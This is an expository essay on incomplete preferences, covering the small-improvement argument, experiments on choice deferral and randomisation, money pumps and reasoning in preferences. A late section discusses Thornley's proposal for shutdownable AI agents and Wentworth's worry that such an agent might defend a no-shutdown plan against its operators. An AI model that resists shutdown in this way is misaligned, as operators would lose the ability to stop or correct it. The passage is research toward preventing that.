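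Whether this is plausible depends on what she is unsure about. Suppose she is unsure about a fact, such as whether she would become a partner in the firm. If she can assign a probability to becoming a partner and knows how much she would value it, she can rank the jobs by expected value, and a small raise will break any tie. Ignorance of the facts therefore explains her answers only if she can't settle on a probability, in which case the gap in her preferences comes from her beliefs.

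The graduate might instead be unsure of her own values. The philosopher Ruth Chang replied with cases in which this is difficult to believe. In one, someone tastes a coffee and a tea and prefers neither. She prefers a slightly more fragrant coffee to the first one, but still doesn't prefer it to the tea. She has just tried all three drinks, so it is hard to see what she could be missing about her own tastes. But nobody can sample whole careers in law and teaching, so for careers the argument depends on how well the graduate knows her own values.

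Some philosophers also object that gaps are irrational, but this would not show that nobody has them, since people can have irrational attitudes. These philosophers argue that gaps expose people to losing sequences of trades called money pumps, or that gaps conflict with a principle about lotteries called negative dominance.

### More than one utility function

Although a single utility function can't represent a gap, a set of them can. A person prefers one option to another only if every function in the set ranks the first higher. If some functions rank A higher and others rank B higher, the pair is a gap.

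Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, illustrate two sources of disagreement with someone who can't decide between two insurance policies. She may not know how likely she is to fall ill, or she may not know how much risk she is willing to bear. Truman Bewley modelled the first problem in the 1980s. His decision maker has one utility function u but a whole set Π of probability distributions, and counts p as at least as good as q only if

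E_π[u(p)] ≥ E_π[u(q)] for every π in Π.

For the second problem, the probabilities are fixed and the tastes are imprecise. In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved that a set U of utility functions can represent such a person's preferences exactly, gaps included. She counts p as at least as good as q if and only if

E[u(p)] ≥ E[u(q)] for every u in U.

The graduate's problem is about her tastes. Suppose she scores each job out of ten for pay and for meaning, by which she mostly means how useful the work is. She values a job at w × meaning + (1 − w) × pay, where w is the weight she gives to meaning. She is sure that w is at least 0.4 and at most 0.7, but hasn't settled on anything more precise. Each value of w gives a different utility function.

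| | Meaning | Pay | Value at w = 0.4 | Value at w = 0.5 | Value at w = 0.6 | Value at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| T+ | 8 | 4.5 | 5.9 | 6.25 | 6.6 | 6.95 |
| L | 4 | 9 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.5 |

T is worth 4 + 4w and L is worth 9 − 5w, so T beats L only if w is above 5/9 (about 0.56). T+ is worth 4.5 + 3.5w and beats L only if w is above about 0.53. Both thresholds lie inside her range of weights, so she has gaps between T and L and between T+ and L. But T+ beats T at every weight in the range, so she prefers T+ to T. These are the answers in the small-improvement argument.

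The gap also remains after larger improvements. Teaching beats law at every weight only if its pay score rises above about 6.3. The graduate could be offered four half-point raises in a row and still be undecided, so the indecision can't be explained by differences too small to notice.

In this model, reasoning narrows the set. Suppose the graduate remembers how bored she was in a well-paid summer job and concludes that meaning deserves a weight of at least 0.6. Teaching beats law at every weight between 0.6 and 0.7, even without the raise, so she now prefers T to L. If she had instead thought about her student debts and concluded that the weight was at most 0.5, law would have beaten both teaching jobs. She might also narrow the range to between 0.5 and 0.6, which would leave both gaps open.

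Narrowing the set of weights never removes a preference. If every weight between 0.4 and 0.7 favours one job, so does every weight between 0.6 and 0.7. This distinguishes completing a ranking from changing one. If the graduate ended up with a weight of 0.2, she would have left her original range and might have to give up preferences she held before.

### What the range stands for

In the model, the graduate's gap could be either uniquely or multiply resolvable. She may already have a precise weight between 0.4 and 0.7 and not know it, or she may have no weight more precise than that range.

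The range might not describe the graduate. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017) reviews methods that start with every ranking compatible with what a person has said so far and call one option "necessarily preferred" to another if all those rankings agree. The mathematics is the same, but pairs may be unranked only because the observer hasn't asked enough questions yet.

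In 1997, the economist Amartya Sen called incompleteness tentative when it comes from limited information and assertive when it comes from an unresolved conflict of values (as reported in Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022, *Choice, deferral, and consistency*). More information or thought may close a tentative gap. An assertive gap is a considered view that the options can't be ranked, so further thought may only confirm it.

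Some decision rules produce assertive gaps. Under one rule that Cailloux and Destercke describe, X counts as at least as good as Y if it scores at least as high on two of three criteria, unless Y is better by two points or more on any criterion. Suppose one option scores (0, 0, 2) and another scores (1, 1, 0). The second scores higher on two criteria, but it doesn't count as at least as good because the first is two points better on the third. The first scores higher on only one criterion, so it doesn't count as at least as good either. Someone who follows this rule has no range of weights to narrow, so she could close the gap only by changing the rule.

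### Incommensurability, parity and vagueness

Philosophers disagree about how to explain cases like T and L. Joseph Raz, Ruth Chang and John Broome wrote mainly about which option is better, not which one a person prefers. But people often try to prefer what is better, so these philosophers' accounts also suggest how far reasoning could settle the graduate's preference.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz called two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good. He treated the small-improvement pattern as the mark of such cases. On his view, the graduate's reasons can make both careers worth choosing without favouring either. She is then free to choose by an act of will, and may come to want one career more than the other, though her reasons did not require that preference.

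Chang argued in 2002 that many such options are comparable after all, because one thing can be "on a par" with another rather than better, worse or equally good. She compared Mozart with Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly a better artist than some dreadful painter. We can imagine a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, leading from the dreadful one up to Michelangelo. Chang claimed that a small improvement in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If so, Mozart is comparable with every painter in the series, including Michelangelo. But the small-improvement argument suggests that neither is better and that they are not equal, so they must stand in a fourth relation.

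The graduate's example casts doubt on the claim about small improvements. A teaching job that scores 6 for meaning and 4 for pay ranks below the law job at every weight between 0.4 and 0.7. If its score for meaning rises to 6.2, it ranks above the law job at a weight of 0.7 but still below it at 0.4, so a small improvement has turned a ranked pair into a gap. Chang could answer that a pair whose ranking depends on the weight is on a par, not incomparable. Wlodek Rabinowicz made a similar proposal in 2008, that two things are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either one to the other.

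If Rabinowicz is right, parity fits the idea of a multiply resolvable gap well, because the graduate may close the gap in either direction. Chang herself thinks that when reasons leave options on a par, people can create new reasons by committing to one option.

Broome suggested in 1997 that the problem is vagueness. Just as a man with some hair may be neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, it may be neither true nor false that teaching is better than law. Each weight between 0.4 and 0.7 is then one acceptable way of making "better" precise. Under each weight, either one job is better or the two are exactly equal, but the result depends on the weight.

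This challenges the small-improvement argument itself. Applied to preferences, it means that the first premise, that the graduate prefers neither job, is not quite true, because it is indeterminate whether she prefers one. She can still make her preferences more precise, much as a council can decide what income counts as low. Some cutoffs would be absurd, but several would be acceptable, and the council's choice among those does not reveal a cutoff that already existed.

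Parity and vagueness therefore both allow reasoning to produce a ranking without implying that it already existed. They differ over whether the graduate has no preference on Monday or an indeterminate one. It is hard to think of an experiment that could distinguish the two, and the experiments on gaps were not designed to.

### Letting people put off a choice

People who have to choose will pick an option even if their preferences have a gap between the options, so experimenters who want to observe gaps must give them an alternative to choosing.

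Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, proposed detecting indecision by letting people postpone a choice. He assumed that a person is undecided between two options if and only if she would rather postpone the choice than commit to either one now. He and Anthony Ziegelmeyer recruited people for two sessions and offered them a choice between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. People who committed in the first session received a small bonus, so anyone who didn't care when she chose had a reason to choose at once.

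An early report of this work, *Are preferences incomplete?*, found some incompleteness in two-thirds of the people whose choices fitted the underlying theory. The average measure of incompleteness was about 17%. Danan and Ziegelmeyer's *Are preferences complete?* (2006) likewise concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

However, people with complete preferences might also pay to wait. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) points out that they might expect their preferences to change, like to keep their options open, or hope to learn something in the meantime.

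Costa-Gomes and colleagues used headsets instead of lotteries. They chose five models with similar prices but different strengths, such as a wireless one from a little-known brand, and showed people all 26 possible sets of two or more. One group had to pick a headset each time. The other could also answer "I'm not choosing now", which cost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second if that set came up for payment. Of the 154 people who could defer, 35% did so at least once, and those people deferred on nearly half of the sets.

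In the first experiment, people could try the headsets on before their final choice, so they may have deferred to learn more. In the second, they could not, but they deferred about as often, which makes missing information a less likely explanation. But 58 people in the first experiment, whom the researchers excluded from the analysis, deferred even when offered only one headset. They had nothing to compare, so at least some people defer for reasons other than a gap in their preferences.

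The people who could defer also made more consistent choices. 71% of them never contradicted themselves, compared with 57% of those who had to choose every time. This comparison overstates the difference, because people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to be inconsistent. Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the share of random choosers who would pass the same test, which reduced the difference from 14 percentage points to about 4.

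Their better evidence comes from a questionnaire about indecisiveness. Among the third of people who described themselves as most indecisive, 78% were fully consistent when they could defer and 47% when they could not. For the most decisive third, the figures were 72% and 70%. This pattern is what we would expect if forcing people to choose causes inconsistency by making them answer where they have gaps, since that should affect indecisive people most.

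### Letting people leave it to chance

In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva let people randomize between options. In one task, the options were a lottery that paid $20 or nothing with equal chances and a sure amount that rose row by row. In each row, people chose the lottery, the sure amount or a random draw between them, whose odds they could set.

Someone with complete preferences who follows expected utility theory would randomise in at most one row. A random draw between two options is worth something between the two, so it can't beat the better one, and only one sure amount can be exactly as good as the lottery. But 72% of the 148 people randomised over a range of amounts, on average from $5.30 to $11.90.

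Each row is a small improvement on the last, offering a little more money, and people kept declining to choose for about nine rows. If they had a set of utility functions, those rows would cover the amounts on which the functions disagree.

Some people with complete preferences also like to randomise. Expected utility theory rules this out, but other theories allow a mixture to be better than either of its parts. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, tried to separate the two explanations for randomising by charging for the random option. They reasoned that someone who wants a mixture should be willing to pay a little for it, whereas someone who can't decide need not be. Their participants chose between bets with known and unknown odds, and about half of them randomised more than once. Of these, according to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, half were never willing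 to pay and about a third always were. Each explanation therefore seems to be true of some people.

Halevy and colleagues designed a stricter test. People bet on which of two shapes was larger, and could again leave the choice to chance. For each bet, they also said what chance of winning the same prize would be equally good, giving either a single number or a range. Suppose someone gives a range of 45% to 55% for both bets and then picks between them by a fair draw. Halevy and colleagues prove that even very general theories of complete preferences can't explain this combination.

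Many choices in their experiment fitted standard theory, but those that did not were often incompatible with the general theories too. This is probably the most convincing evidence of gaps, because the test rules out many alternatives. But everyone prefers more money to less, so these gaps come from imprecise beliefs about which shape is larger, unlike the graduate's gap, which comes from imprecise tastes.

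### Letting people say they don't know

Nielsen and Rigotti studied both sources. They asked 639 people to compare gambles that paid different amounts depending on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else. People could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same or answer "I don't know how I rank" them.

Nielsen and Rigotti gave people a reason to answer carefully by telling them that an algorithm would learn from their answers and pick a gamble for them at the end. The algorithm ignored any comparison they answered with "I don't know", so people had a reason to give that answer when a guess might mislead the algorithm. Halevy and colleagues object that this does not guarantee honest answers.

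Over 50 comparisons, 39% of people said at least once that they didn't know, but these answers made up only about 3% of the total. In a version with hidden payments and deliberately complicated gambles, 76% said so at least once.

Two results suggest that "I don't know" did not simply mean "about the same". When people compared a gamble with itself, 93% called it a tie and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. The gambles people couldn't rank also tended to differ more in their payments than the ones they called equal. The second result would be expected if gaps arise from large trade-offs, such as between a more meaningful job and one that pays much more.

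Most of the gaps seem to have come from tastes. Among people who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported a gap, but so did 36% of those who were certain. When Nielsen and Rigotti told new participants the exact probability, 37% reported a gap. They knew everything relevant about the gambles, so more information could not have helped them. They presumably had not settled how much risk to accept for how much money.

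Nielsen and Rigotti also had everyone make the same comparisons without the option of saying "I don't know". In 14% of cases where people had stated a preference with all four answers available, they chose the other gamble when they had to pick one. If each reversal reveals a gap, 98% of people had at least one. Cailloux and Destercke would accept this reading, since they define a preference as an attraction that stays the same over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes of context. But that definition counts every slip as a gap, and Nielsen and Rigotti acknowledge that they can't rule out random variation.

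The study found that people reversed their choices most often on the comparisons that others said they couldn't rank, with correlations of about 0.8. This fits the idea that reversals reflect gaps, but it would also fit noise if those gambles were close in value for many people. The 39% who reported a gap are better evidence, and that figure is probably an underestimate because people can report only the gaps they know about.

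### What people do when they have to choose

When people have to choose despite a gap, their answers still follow a pattern. Agranov and Ortoleva also gave people the lottery task without the option to randomise. For 82% of those who had a range and made orderly choices, the switch from the lottery to the sure amount fell within that range. They behaved like the graduate when she settles on one weight between 0.4 and 0.7.

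People are less consistent when they are forced to choose. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, 4.0% of forced choices violated transitivity, compared with 1.7% of the preferences people stated when they had other answers available. But this inconsistency may decrease with practice. When Costa-Gomes and colleagues required people to choose a headset every time, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new set, although participants received no new information about the headsets. They may have been settling trade-offs they had left open, or discovering a ranking they already had. People who were free to defer showed no clear improvement.

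## Whether an agent with gaps must close them

Some philosophers think gaps risk something worse than inconsistent choices. A person with gaps could take a series of steps, each of which her preferences allow, and end up with something worse than she started with. If so, she has a motive to close her gaps even when she can find no reason to favour either option.

### The money pump

Suppose the graduate holds an offer of T+, the teaching job with the raise, and a recruiter lets her trade offers. On Tuesday she can swap T+ for the law job, L. She has a gap between them, so her preferences allow the swap. On Wednesday she can swap L for T, the teaching job without the raise, and her preferences allow that too. If she makes both swaps, she ends up with T when she could have kept T+.

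A tie between T and L would have protected her, since the raise would have broken it and she would have refused the first swap.

Chang suggested a case like this in 1997. To turn it into an argument for completeness, one needs five premises.

1. The graduate prefers T+ to T and has a gap between L and each of them.
2. When she prefers neither of two options she may choose either, so she might actually make both swaps.
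3. What she turned down earlier has no bearing on what she may choose now.
4. She knows from the start which swaps the recruiter will offer.
5. A rational person does not knowingly end up with something worse than she could have kept.

Without the fourth premise, we could blame her loss on ignorance. The second and third premises imply that each swap is acceptable on its own, while the fifth implies that making both is not. Defenders of completeness add that a series of choices can't be irrational if each choice and the preferences behind it are rational. They conclude that her preferences are irrational.

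Some of them understand a preference as a disposition to rank two options when comparing them. On this view, the argument applies only to gaps that remain after the comparison, so it doesn't cover any pair that the graduate could rank by thinking for a minute on Tuesday morning.

The trader who exploited the gamblers' preference reversals offered them trades they wanted at every step. The graduate has nothing against either swap but doesn't want either one, so a recruiter who hoped to profit from her might find that she takes the law job and stops.

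### A rule for choosing with gaps

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, bases a reply on this weakness. An agent can adopt the rule of never choosing an option if she has already turned down one she prefers to it. Once the graduate has given up T+, the rule forbids her to take T, so she keeps L. She doesn't prefer T to L, so by her own preferences she loses nothing by following the rule.

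Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent choose against a preference. The proof assumes that her preferences are transitive, that she knows what trades are coming and that she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she can either keep A or move on to a choice between B and C. If B and C were both worse than A, she would foresee this and keep A, so if she moves on, at least one of them is not worse. Now suppose she moves on and B is worse than A, so the rule requires her to take C. If she preferred B to C, then by transitivity C would also be worse than A, and she would have kept A. So she doesn't prefer B to C, and taking C doesn't go against her preferences.

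If the recruiter had offered her a choice between L and T without ever mentioning T+, she could have taken either under the rule, so the rule does not amount to a preference for L over T.

Thornley's larger target is a belief common among AI safety researchers. They often cite "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that an agent will be liable to choose strategies that are worse by its own standards unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility. They infer that advanced AI systems will be expected-utility maximisers. Thornley went through the theorems that people cite and found none that proves the claim about strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, is that an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory if and only if they satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness. Nothing in it concerns losses. The complete class theorem does concern inferior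 strategies, but it assumes completeness. The money pump is an attempt to derive completeness from the avoidance of loss, but it is an argument with premises that one can deny, not a theorem.

### Whether the past may count

Thornley's rule denies the third premise. Defenders of that premise say that on Wednesday T+ is gone whatever the graduate does, so it is a sunk cost and can't count against T. They can also build a longer series of offers in which a cautious agent has to lose, if they are right that lost options don't count.

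Let T− be the teaching job with a lower salary than T, and L− the law job with a small pay cut. The graduate holds T+ and will keep it if she refuses every offer.

1. The recruiter first offers T.
2. If she refuses, he offers T−.
3. If she refuses again, he offers L.
4. If she refuses a third time, he offers L−.

She works backwards. At the last step she has a gap between T+ and L−, so she might end up with either. Refusing L at the third step could therefore leave her with L−, which is worse than L, and could not get her anything she prefers to L. Being cautious, she would accept L. The second step is then in effect a choice between T− and L, and since she has a gap there too, she might take T−. So refusing T at the first step could leave her with T−, which is worse than T, and could not get her anything she prefers to T. She accepts T, though she could have had T+ by refusing four times.

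This argument works only if she can't rely on her own later choices. If she follows Thornley's rule, she knows that after turning down L she will not take L−, so she can safely hold out for T+. The longer series depends on the third premise as much as the short one does, so it adds no independent support for completeness.

The third premise is most persuasive when honouring the past would mean giving up something one now prefers. The graduate gives up nothing she prefers, because her preferences allow either L or T and the memory of T+ only determines which one she takes. To escape the money pump, she only needs to be permitted to follow the rule, even if ignoring that memory would perhaps be rational too. As Thornley (2025) points out in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, even this permission matters little for artificial agents. If engineers can build an agent that makes a plan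 and sticks to it, money pumps give that agent no reason to complete its preferences, whether or not philosophers consider it rational.

### Choosing among plans

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) develops this kind of reply into a general theory. An agent who follows Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, compares whole plans, which specify what she will do at every choice she might face. She discards any plan that is worse than another available one. If several remain, she may follow any that was not already worse than another at an earlier point. On Tuesday the graduate can plan to keep T+, to swap once and keep L, or to swap twice and end with T. She discards the last plan because it is worse than the first. On Wednesday her preferences allow both L and T, but on Tuesday the plan that ends in T was already worse than keeping T+, so she keeps L.

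Petersen distinguishes two kinds of safety. An agent is unexploitable if her preferences never compel her to accept a sure loss. She is opportunistic if she also never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain even when her preferences permit it. The graduate who carelessly swaps twice is unexploitable but not opportunistic. Petersen proves that agents who follow the rule are both, provided their preferences don't run in a circle. Petersen also proves that those who plan by working backwards stay safe even when they are uncertain about the future.

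But such an agent may gradually come to behave as if her preferences were complete. Petersen considers a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there. This doesn't mean the mule prefers hay, because at first it could have gone either way.

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the rule only moves the completing of preferences to the beginning. The agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had whatever complete ranking fits that plan. He and Petersen disagree less about the mule's behaviour than about which part of it matters. Petersen seems right about what the mule wants, since a direction picked at random isn't evidence of a preference between hay and water. But the direction may be all that matters to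 someone who has to live with the mule.

Petersen also has results for agents who discover unforeseen choices. If the new choices involve only options they already knew about, none of their gaps closes. If new options appear, some gaps may close in practice, but at least as many options stay open as there are classes of comparable options. That bound assumes that if A can be ranked against B, and B against C, then A can be ranked against C. The graduate's preferences don't meet this assumption, because she can rank both of her jobs above a law job that is as dull as L and pays as badly as T, but can't rank the two against each other. So the bound doesn't cover her, though it would cover an agent whose options fall into separate classes, comparable within each class but not between them.

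### Committing in advance

Wentworth had argued that an agent with gaps could avoid bad outcomes by accepting only trades it preferred. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell retract this, because such an agent misses gains. They imagine two friends who share a pizza and trade it only when both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the first friend likes anchovy more than either and the second likes it less than either. If they have mushroom and can get pepperoni only by trading for anchovy first, the second friend will veto the trade for anchovy, and the first would veto the trade from anchovy to pepperoni. They would do better to sign a contract beforehand in which each gives up a veto.

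The graduate's preferences have the same structure, with T in the role of mushroom, L of anchovy and T+ of pepperoni. Suppose she is equally likely to start with T or L, and will be able to swap first T for L and then L for T+. If she refuses every swap to an option she doesn't prefer, she ends up with T half the time and L half the time. If she instead commits in advance to making the first swap whenever she can and tossing a coin to decide on the second, she will always hold L after the first round and end up with L half the time and T+ half the time. Her chance of getting L is the same under both policies, but the commitment gives her a half chance of T+ instead of a half chance of T.

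Wentworth and Lorell argue that an agent can make some random commitment of this kind whenever its preferences show the small-improvement pattern. They conclude that such preferences are unstable and that agents will tend to complete them.

Thornley replied that the missed gains come from the policy of refusing, not from the gaps. If the graduate starts with T and sees both swaps coming, she can plan to take L and then T+ without forming a new preference between teaching and law. If she doesn't see the second swap coming, she won't know she missed anything, so she has no motive to change. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is odd for their traders to think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They suggest the foresight might come from somewhere else, such as a designer, evolution or the process that trains an AI system.

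Wentworth also objected that real agents seldom know which trades they will be offered. Thornley answered that they can treat an uncertain trade as a gamble. Suppose the graduate holds T and thinks that if she takes L, she has an even chance of being able to swap it later for T+. At a weight of 0.4 on meaning, this gamble is worth 6.45 and T is worth 5.6. At a weight of 0.7, the gamble is worth about 6.2 and T is worth 6.8. She has a gap between the gamble and T, so keeping T is not a loss by her own standards.

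Wentworth and Lorell show that someone with foresight can improve a short-sighted agent by completing its preferences. Thornley and Petersen show that an agent who can plan and remember need not lose anything by keeping the gaps in its preferences. Real people and AI systems plan imperfectly, and these arguments don't settle the empirical question of how much pressure such agents are under to close their gaps.

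The dispute matters to AI safety because Thornley wants to build agents whose gaps stay open. An agent with complete preferences will rarely be exactly indifferent about when its operators shut it down, so it may try to prevent shutdown or cause it. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between possible "lives" of the same length, and none between a shorter life and a longer one, however good either might be. He defines preference by behaviour, so lacking a preference here means choosing at random. In training, agents would earn less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, and could not see which lengths they had chosen before. He and his co-workers found that this worked well on some simple agents. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent would pursue its goals as if it were certain that it could not affect its chances of being shut down.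 Wentworth worries that it might instead pick a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, and then defend that plan against its operators. The agent also has no obvious reason to preserve its gaps, since a new preference between two lives would lead only to choices that it already regards as permissible.

### Gambles between unranked options

Someone who plans well can avoid money pumps, but gaps also cause a difficulty even in a single choice. Suppose the graduate can take a job at a legal charity or toss a fair coin to get T or L.

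| | Meaning | Pay | Value at w = 0.4 | Value at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 5.5 | 6 | 5.8 | 5.65 |
| T | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| L | 4 | 9 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Coin toss (average of T and L) | 6 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.15 |

She has a gap between the charity and T, and another between the charity and L. But the coin toss is worth half a point more than the charity at every weight, so she prefers the coin toss. This is odd, because the toss can only give her T or L, and she doesn't prefer either of them to the charity.

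Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, turns the oddity into a formal conflict. Under his principle of negative dominance, someone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The graduate violates this principle. It is hardly controversial when preferences are complete. If someone with complete preferences prefers no outcome of the first gamble to any outcome of the second, she considers every outcome of the second at least as good as every outcome of the first, and nobody would then prefer the first gamble.

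The problem comes from independence, another of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. It requires someone who prefers one gamble to another to keep that preference when both are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportions. Anyone who values gambles by their averages at each weight, as the graduate does, satisfies independence. Lederman proves that when preferences have gaps over a rich enough set of options, independence and negative dominance can't both hold, given some other plausible assumptions. An agent without gaps can satisfy both, which might seem a reason to close the gaps.

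Lederman instead keeps the gaps and negative dominance, gives up independence, and shows that the resulting theory is consistent. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that if gaps are rational, we should reject negative dominance. In their example, a new employee can take $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday, or a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The toss averages $150,000 and 30 days. If she values money and holidays in proportion to their amounts, she will presumably prefer the sure package, since it is better than the toss's average in both respects, even if she can't rank it against either outcome of the toss. On their view, people who follow negative dominance care about overall rankings of outcomes when they should care about what makes the outcomes good.

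For someone like the graduate, Francis and Gustafsson's argument is stronger. Her preferences come from caring about meaning and pay, and the coin toss offers more of each on average. But she has to keep whatever the toss gives her. Once the coin has landed, her preferences would allow her to exchange the result for the charity job. If she would do that however it landed, she would always end up with the charity job, which she liked less than the toss.

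### Closing a gap without a reason

An agent with gaps can therefore avoid sure losses, but closing the gaps may be easier and more comfortable than planning around them. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* offers a formal model in which people dislike keeping a gap open. They may dislike the gap itself, so that a single unranked pair makes a set of options less attractive, or they may dislike the disadvantages it brings them.

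Suppose by Friday the graduate puts a weight of 0.6 on meaning and prefers teaching. She may have remembered her dull summer job and concluded that meaning matters at least that much. Or she may have grown tired of the recruiter, picked 0.6 from the middle of her range and resolved to stick to it. Either way, she can no longer be money-pumped. But a weight of 0.5, under which she prefers law, would have protected her equally well. Like the penalties in the betting markets, the danger of loss gives her no reason to choose one ranking over another. Wentworth and Lorell's scheme makes this explicit, since random numbers can decide which ranking the agent ends up with.

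One way to tell the two cases apart is to imagine that the recruiter went away. The graduate who picked a number would then have no reason to keep it, while the graduate who remembered her summer job would still have her reason. They would also respond differently if a weight of 0.6 implied turning down a job they found themselves wanting. The first could pick another number, but the second would have to ask whether she had misjudged how much the boredom mattered.

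So if the graduate adopts a preference only to avoid loss, it reflects her wish not to be exploited, and perhaps her wish to be done with the question, but not a view about teaching and law. It would mislead someone who wanted to know which job she valued more.

Commitment, which Chang thinks can create new reasons, is a harder case. After a year, a graduate who commits herself to teaching may have pupils who depend on her and may see herself as a teacher, and she can cite both as reasons not to go into law. It would be strange to say that this preference isn't hers because she could once have chosen law. But she couldn't have cited either reason on the Monday when her friend first asked.

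## How a preference can be the conclusion of reasoning

The graduate who picks a weight to get rid of the recruiter forms a preference without reasoning her way to it. To say what she should have done differently, we need an account of how reasoning can end in a preference. Most accounts of reasoning are about beliefs, but the philosopher John Broome asked in *Reasoning with preferences?* (2006) whether people can also reason from preferences to preferences.

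Decision theorists say that rational preferences are transitive, but they seldom explain how someone could make her preferences transitive by reasoning. Suppose a woman prefers cycling to walking and walking to driving, and has never compared cycling with driving. If she keeps both preferences, transitivity requires her to prefer cycling to driving.

In the second-order model Broome describes, she comes to prefer cycling to driving by reasoning from beliefs about her own mind. She notices that she has the two preferences, recalls that rational preferences are transitive, and concludes that she ought to prefer cycling to driving. But this doesn't follow, because she could also comply with transitivity by giving up one of the preferences she started with. Even if it did follow, she would have only a belief about what she ought to prefer. Someone who believes she ought to phone her mother can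 form the intention to phone, but people can't usually acquire a preference by intending to have it.

Broome favours a first-order model, in which the woman reasons with the preferences themselves and needs no beliefs about them. A child who believes that school is closed if it snows, and that it is snowing, can conclude that school is closed without having the concept of a belief. In *Practical Reasoning and Inference*, Broome describes reasoning as a rule-governed operation on "marked contents", each of which is a proposition together with the type of attitude one has towards it. The type matters because "I shall attend the conference" leads to different conclusions when it is an intention than when it is a prediction. If I intend to attend and believe that I can't unless I register, I can conclude by intending to register.

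To reason like this in words, people need a way to express a preference without reporting that they have it. Jonathan Dancy suggested to Broome that English speakers do this with "rather". Dietrich and Staras (2022), in *Reasoning in attitudes*, put the cyclist's reasoning this way: "Rather bike than walk. Rather walk than drive. So, rather bike than drive." She doesn't mention her preferences in any of these sentences, and in the last one she expresses a preference she didn't have before.

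### Forming a preference and finding one out

Dietrich and Staras call this reasoning *in* attitudes and contrast it with reasoning *about* attitudes. The cyclist would be reasoning about her attitudes if she said to herself, "I prefer cycling to walking and walking to driving, so I prefer cycling to driving." Her husband could make the same inference about her. The conclusion is a belief about her preferences, which is false if she hasn't yet compared cycling with driving. The inference is reliable only for people whose preferences are already transitive, and they have little need to reason in preferences.

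Someone who infers a person's whole ranking from a few of her answers is reasoning about her preferences. If she has not done the corresponding reasoning herself, the inferred ranking describes what she would conclude, which may differ from what she now prefers. An observer can make such inferences without assuming that people are rational. Dietrich and Staras imagine Ann, who always intends the opposite of what she believes she ought to do. Anyone who knows this can predict her intentions from her beliefs.

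So the cyclist formed a new preference rather than merely discovering one she already had. This supports the extension claim, that people can extend their rankings by reasoning, but not the openness claim. Her two earlier preferences already fixed the new one, so the gap was uniquely resolvable.

A belief about oneself can also help to create the preference it describes. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), a thought such as "I am the kind of person who likes rock music" is the result of a kind of pattern completion rather than a report of a stored utility function. The mind fills in the answer from memories, the social setting and the person's sense of who she is. Broome would not count this as reasoning, because he reserves the word for a conscious act in which a person follows a rule that seems right to her. Coherence shifts probably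 aren't reasoning by this strict standard either.

### The formal model

Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, turned Broome's account into mathematics. A person's constitution, C, is the set of all the attitudes she holds at a given time, including beliefs, intentions and preferences. A reasoning rule is a pair (P, k), where P is a set of premise attitudes and k is a conclusion attitude. If she holds everything in P, the rule adds k:

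C′ = C ∪ {k} if P ⊆ C, and C′ = C otherwise.

A constitution is reachable if she can get to it from her present one by applying her rules some number of times. The rules can only add attitudes. Their premises must be attitudes she has, so no rule can start from the fact that she lacks one.

Suppose the graduate prefers T+ (teaching with the raise) to T, and T to T− (teaching with a lower salary). She hasn't compared T+ with T−, and she has no preference between the law job, L, and any of the teaching jobs. Her only rule is transitivity. Writing X ≻ Y for a preference for X over Y, and leaving out her other attitudes, she starts with

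C = {T+ ≻ T, T ≻ T−}.

Both premises of the rule are present, so she adds T+ ≻ T−. The three teaching jobs are then fully ranked, but L remains unranked however long she keeps applying the rule. If she acquires a preference about L in some other way, transitivity may extend it to other pairs.

| New preference | What transitivity adds | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| T ≻ L | T+ ≻ L | L and T− |
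| L ≻ T | L ≻ T− | L and T+ |
| L ≻ T+ | L ≻ T and L ≻ T− | Nothing |
| T− ≻ L | T ≻ L and T+ ≻ L | Nothing |

A single new preference can therefore complete the ranking, but this rule can't supply it.

### What reasoning can and cannot secure

Dietrich and colleagues asked whether better rules would help. They sorted the requirements that a theory of rationality might impose into types and proved which types reasoning can achieve. A set of rules achieves a requirement if anyone who keeps applying the rules until nothing new follows ends up satisfying the requirement, whatever their initial attitudes.

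| Requirement | What it demands | Example | Can reasoning achieve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closedness | Anyone who holds all of P also holds c | Transitivity | Yes, without creating inconsistency |
| Consistency | Nobody holds all of F together | Not preferring both T to L and L to T | No |
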